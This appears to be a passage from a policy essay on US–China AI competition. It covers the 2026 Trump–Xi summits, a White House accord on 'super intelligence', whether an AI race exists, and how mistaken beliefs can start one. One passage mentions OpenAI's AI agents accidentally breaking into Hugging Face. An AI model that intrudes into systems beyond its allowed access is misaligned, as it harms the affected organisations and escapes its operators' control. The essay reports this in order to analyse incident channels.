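Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres are the nearest example of the physical attacks that analysts have discussed. But Iran was at war with the United States, and states at war ordinarily hit targets to disrupt the enemy's armed forces. Iran is also far behind the leading AI developers, so it had no lead to protect and was in no position to catch up. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable in a war, but they are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme.

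### What the US–China summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw no major breakthrough on technology. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, arguing that the meeting had helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue.

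In Washington in September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel was still vague when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) describes only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other.

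Such a channel could help avoid some mistakes. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might think the US government had ordered it. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, so the channel would work better if the two sides could also exchange evidence. It would do little to discourage preventive action, because it deals only with incidents that have already happened.

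The Shenzhen meeting produced one statement about military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the other could verify its compliance.

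None of the summits limited how fast either country develops AI. After the September meeting, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most measurements of released models suggest. Amodei argues that a longer lead gives the United States more room to slow down. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the leading country has no reason to open up its work to the other.

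Xi's public position is more cooperative. At the White House, he said both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, and he called on them to stop guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). He repeated the point about human control in Shenzhen. He gave up little by saying this, and the country that is behind benefits if the one ahead slows down. But he could also be sincere, since an uncontrolled American system would harm China too.

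The dispute over chips continued throughout. The United States issued its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

### What Washington has asked of AI companies

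On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the process. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but acknowledged that nobody could enforce it in court, according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law, which would matter most for companies that have not made them. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’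 accord*.

At the same event, Trump predicted a winner and a loser and said "you're probably not going to have a second place", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the deployment example, the first deployment moves to month 0 because second place is worthless. The accord calls for companies to be careful, but Trump's description of the prize gives them a reason to hurry. The executive order he signed that day does little to change this, because it mainly requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

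On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His support for safety rules therefore depends on what a rival does, much as the companies' commitments do.

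### Whether there is a race to win

American and Chinese developers clearly compete for customers, talent and prestige. People disagree about whether they are also in a race, which would have a finish line and a prize that the loser couldn't later share.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. In their view, a country could turn a lead in military AI into a permanent victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening the rival with annihilation. They think politicians who talk about winning should say whether they mean one of these.

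They also argue that knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and could concentrate on it. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Chinese companies have also learnt directly from American models. Anthropic has described distillation campaigns in which three of them used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

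Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, both of which depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. By the same reasoning, a lasting American lead is more plausible in chips than in the models that run on them.

The hardest case for their argument is AI that speeds up its own development. They expect diminishing returns, and think a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote in May 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding weakens their claim about diminishing returns, at least for now. It doesn't show that the lead will last, because the best Chinese open-weight model is still only about three months behind. But even a short lead could be decisive if the leader used it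 to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's defences. Whether the leader could do that depends less on how fast knowledge spreads than on whether Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons holds.

#### What China wants

Some analysts think Chinese leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI first. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. It sets targets for AI adoption, including 90 percent for AI devices and agents by 2030, but no date for building AGI.

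Others point to what Chinese companies do and say. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing infrastructure over three years. That is a large investment, although Amazon alone spent more on capital projects in 2025. The Chinese government's 2017 plan also aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

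A government can want wide adoption of AI while some of its companies pursue AGI. China also doesn't need to be racing for AGI to put pressure on American companies, because a cheap Chinese model that is nearly as good as an American one takes customers from them.

#### Who benefits from the story

American companies have often used competition with China to argue for what they wanted. In 2018, as Transformer recounts, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote MAIM, told the president in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

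A company can profit from a true claim, so these examples are a reason to check the claim, not to reject it. Other companies profit from playing down the threat. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, said the Diffusion Rule would do nothing for American security. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

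### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could start one by creating a security dilemma, in which each country takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

In the worked example at the start, a developer acts first if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. Suppose US officials put the chance that China is racing for AGI at 30 percent, so they are willing to wait. They then see China rapidly expanding its chip production. If there is a 90 percent chance that China would do this if it were racing, and a 30 percent chance if it were not, the officials should raise their estimate to 56 percent, which is enough to make them race.

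But if the United States had already cut off China's chip imports, even a China with no interest in AGI would want to make more chips of its own. If it would do so with a probability of 90 percent, the expansion is not evidence of a race, and the estimate should stay at 30 percent. Officials who forget that their own controls prompted the expansion will mistake it for evidence of a race and start racing. That gives a China that had been willing to wait a good reason to race too, which makes the officials' estimate correct.

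Discovering the mistake later may not help, as with the missile gap, and by then the other side may have responded to the build-up.

Evidence from before the export controls is a better guide to what China wanted, because China can't have been reacting to them yet. Its plans of 2014 and 2017 show that the government already meant to lead in chips and AI. Their 2030 targets fit a long industrial policy better than a sprint to AGI.
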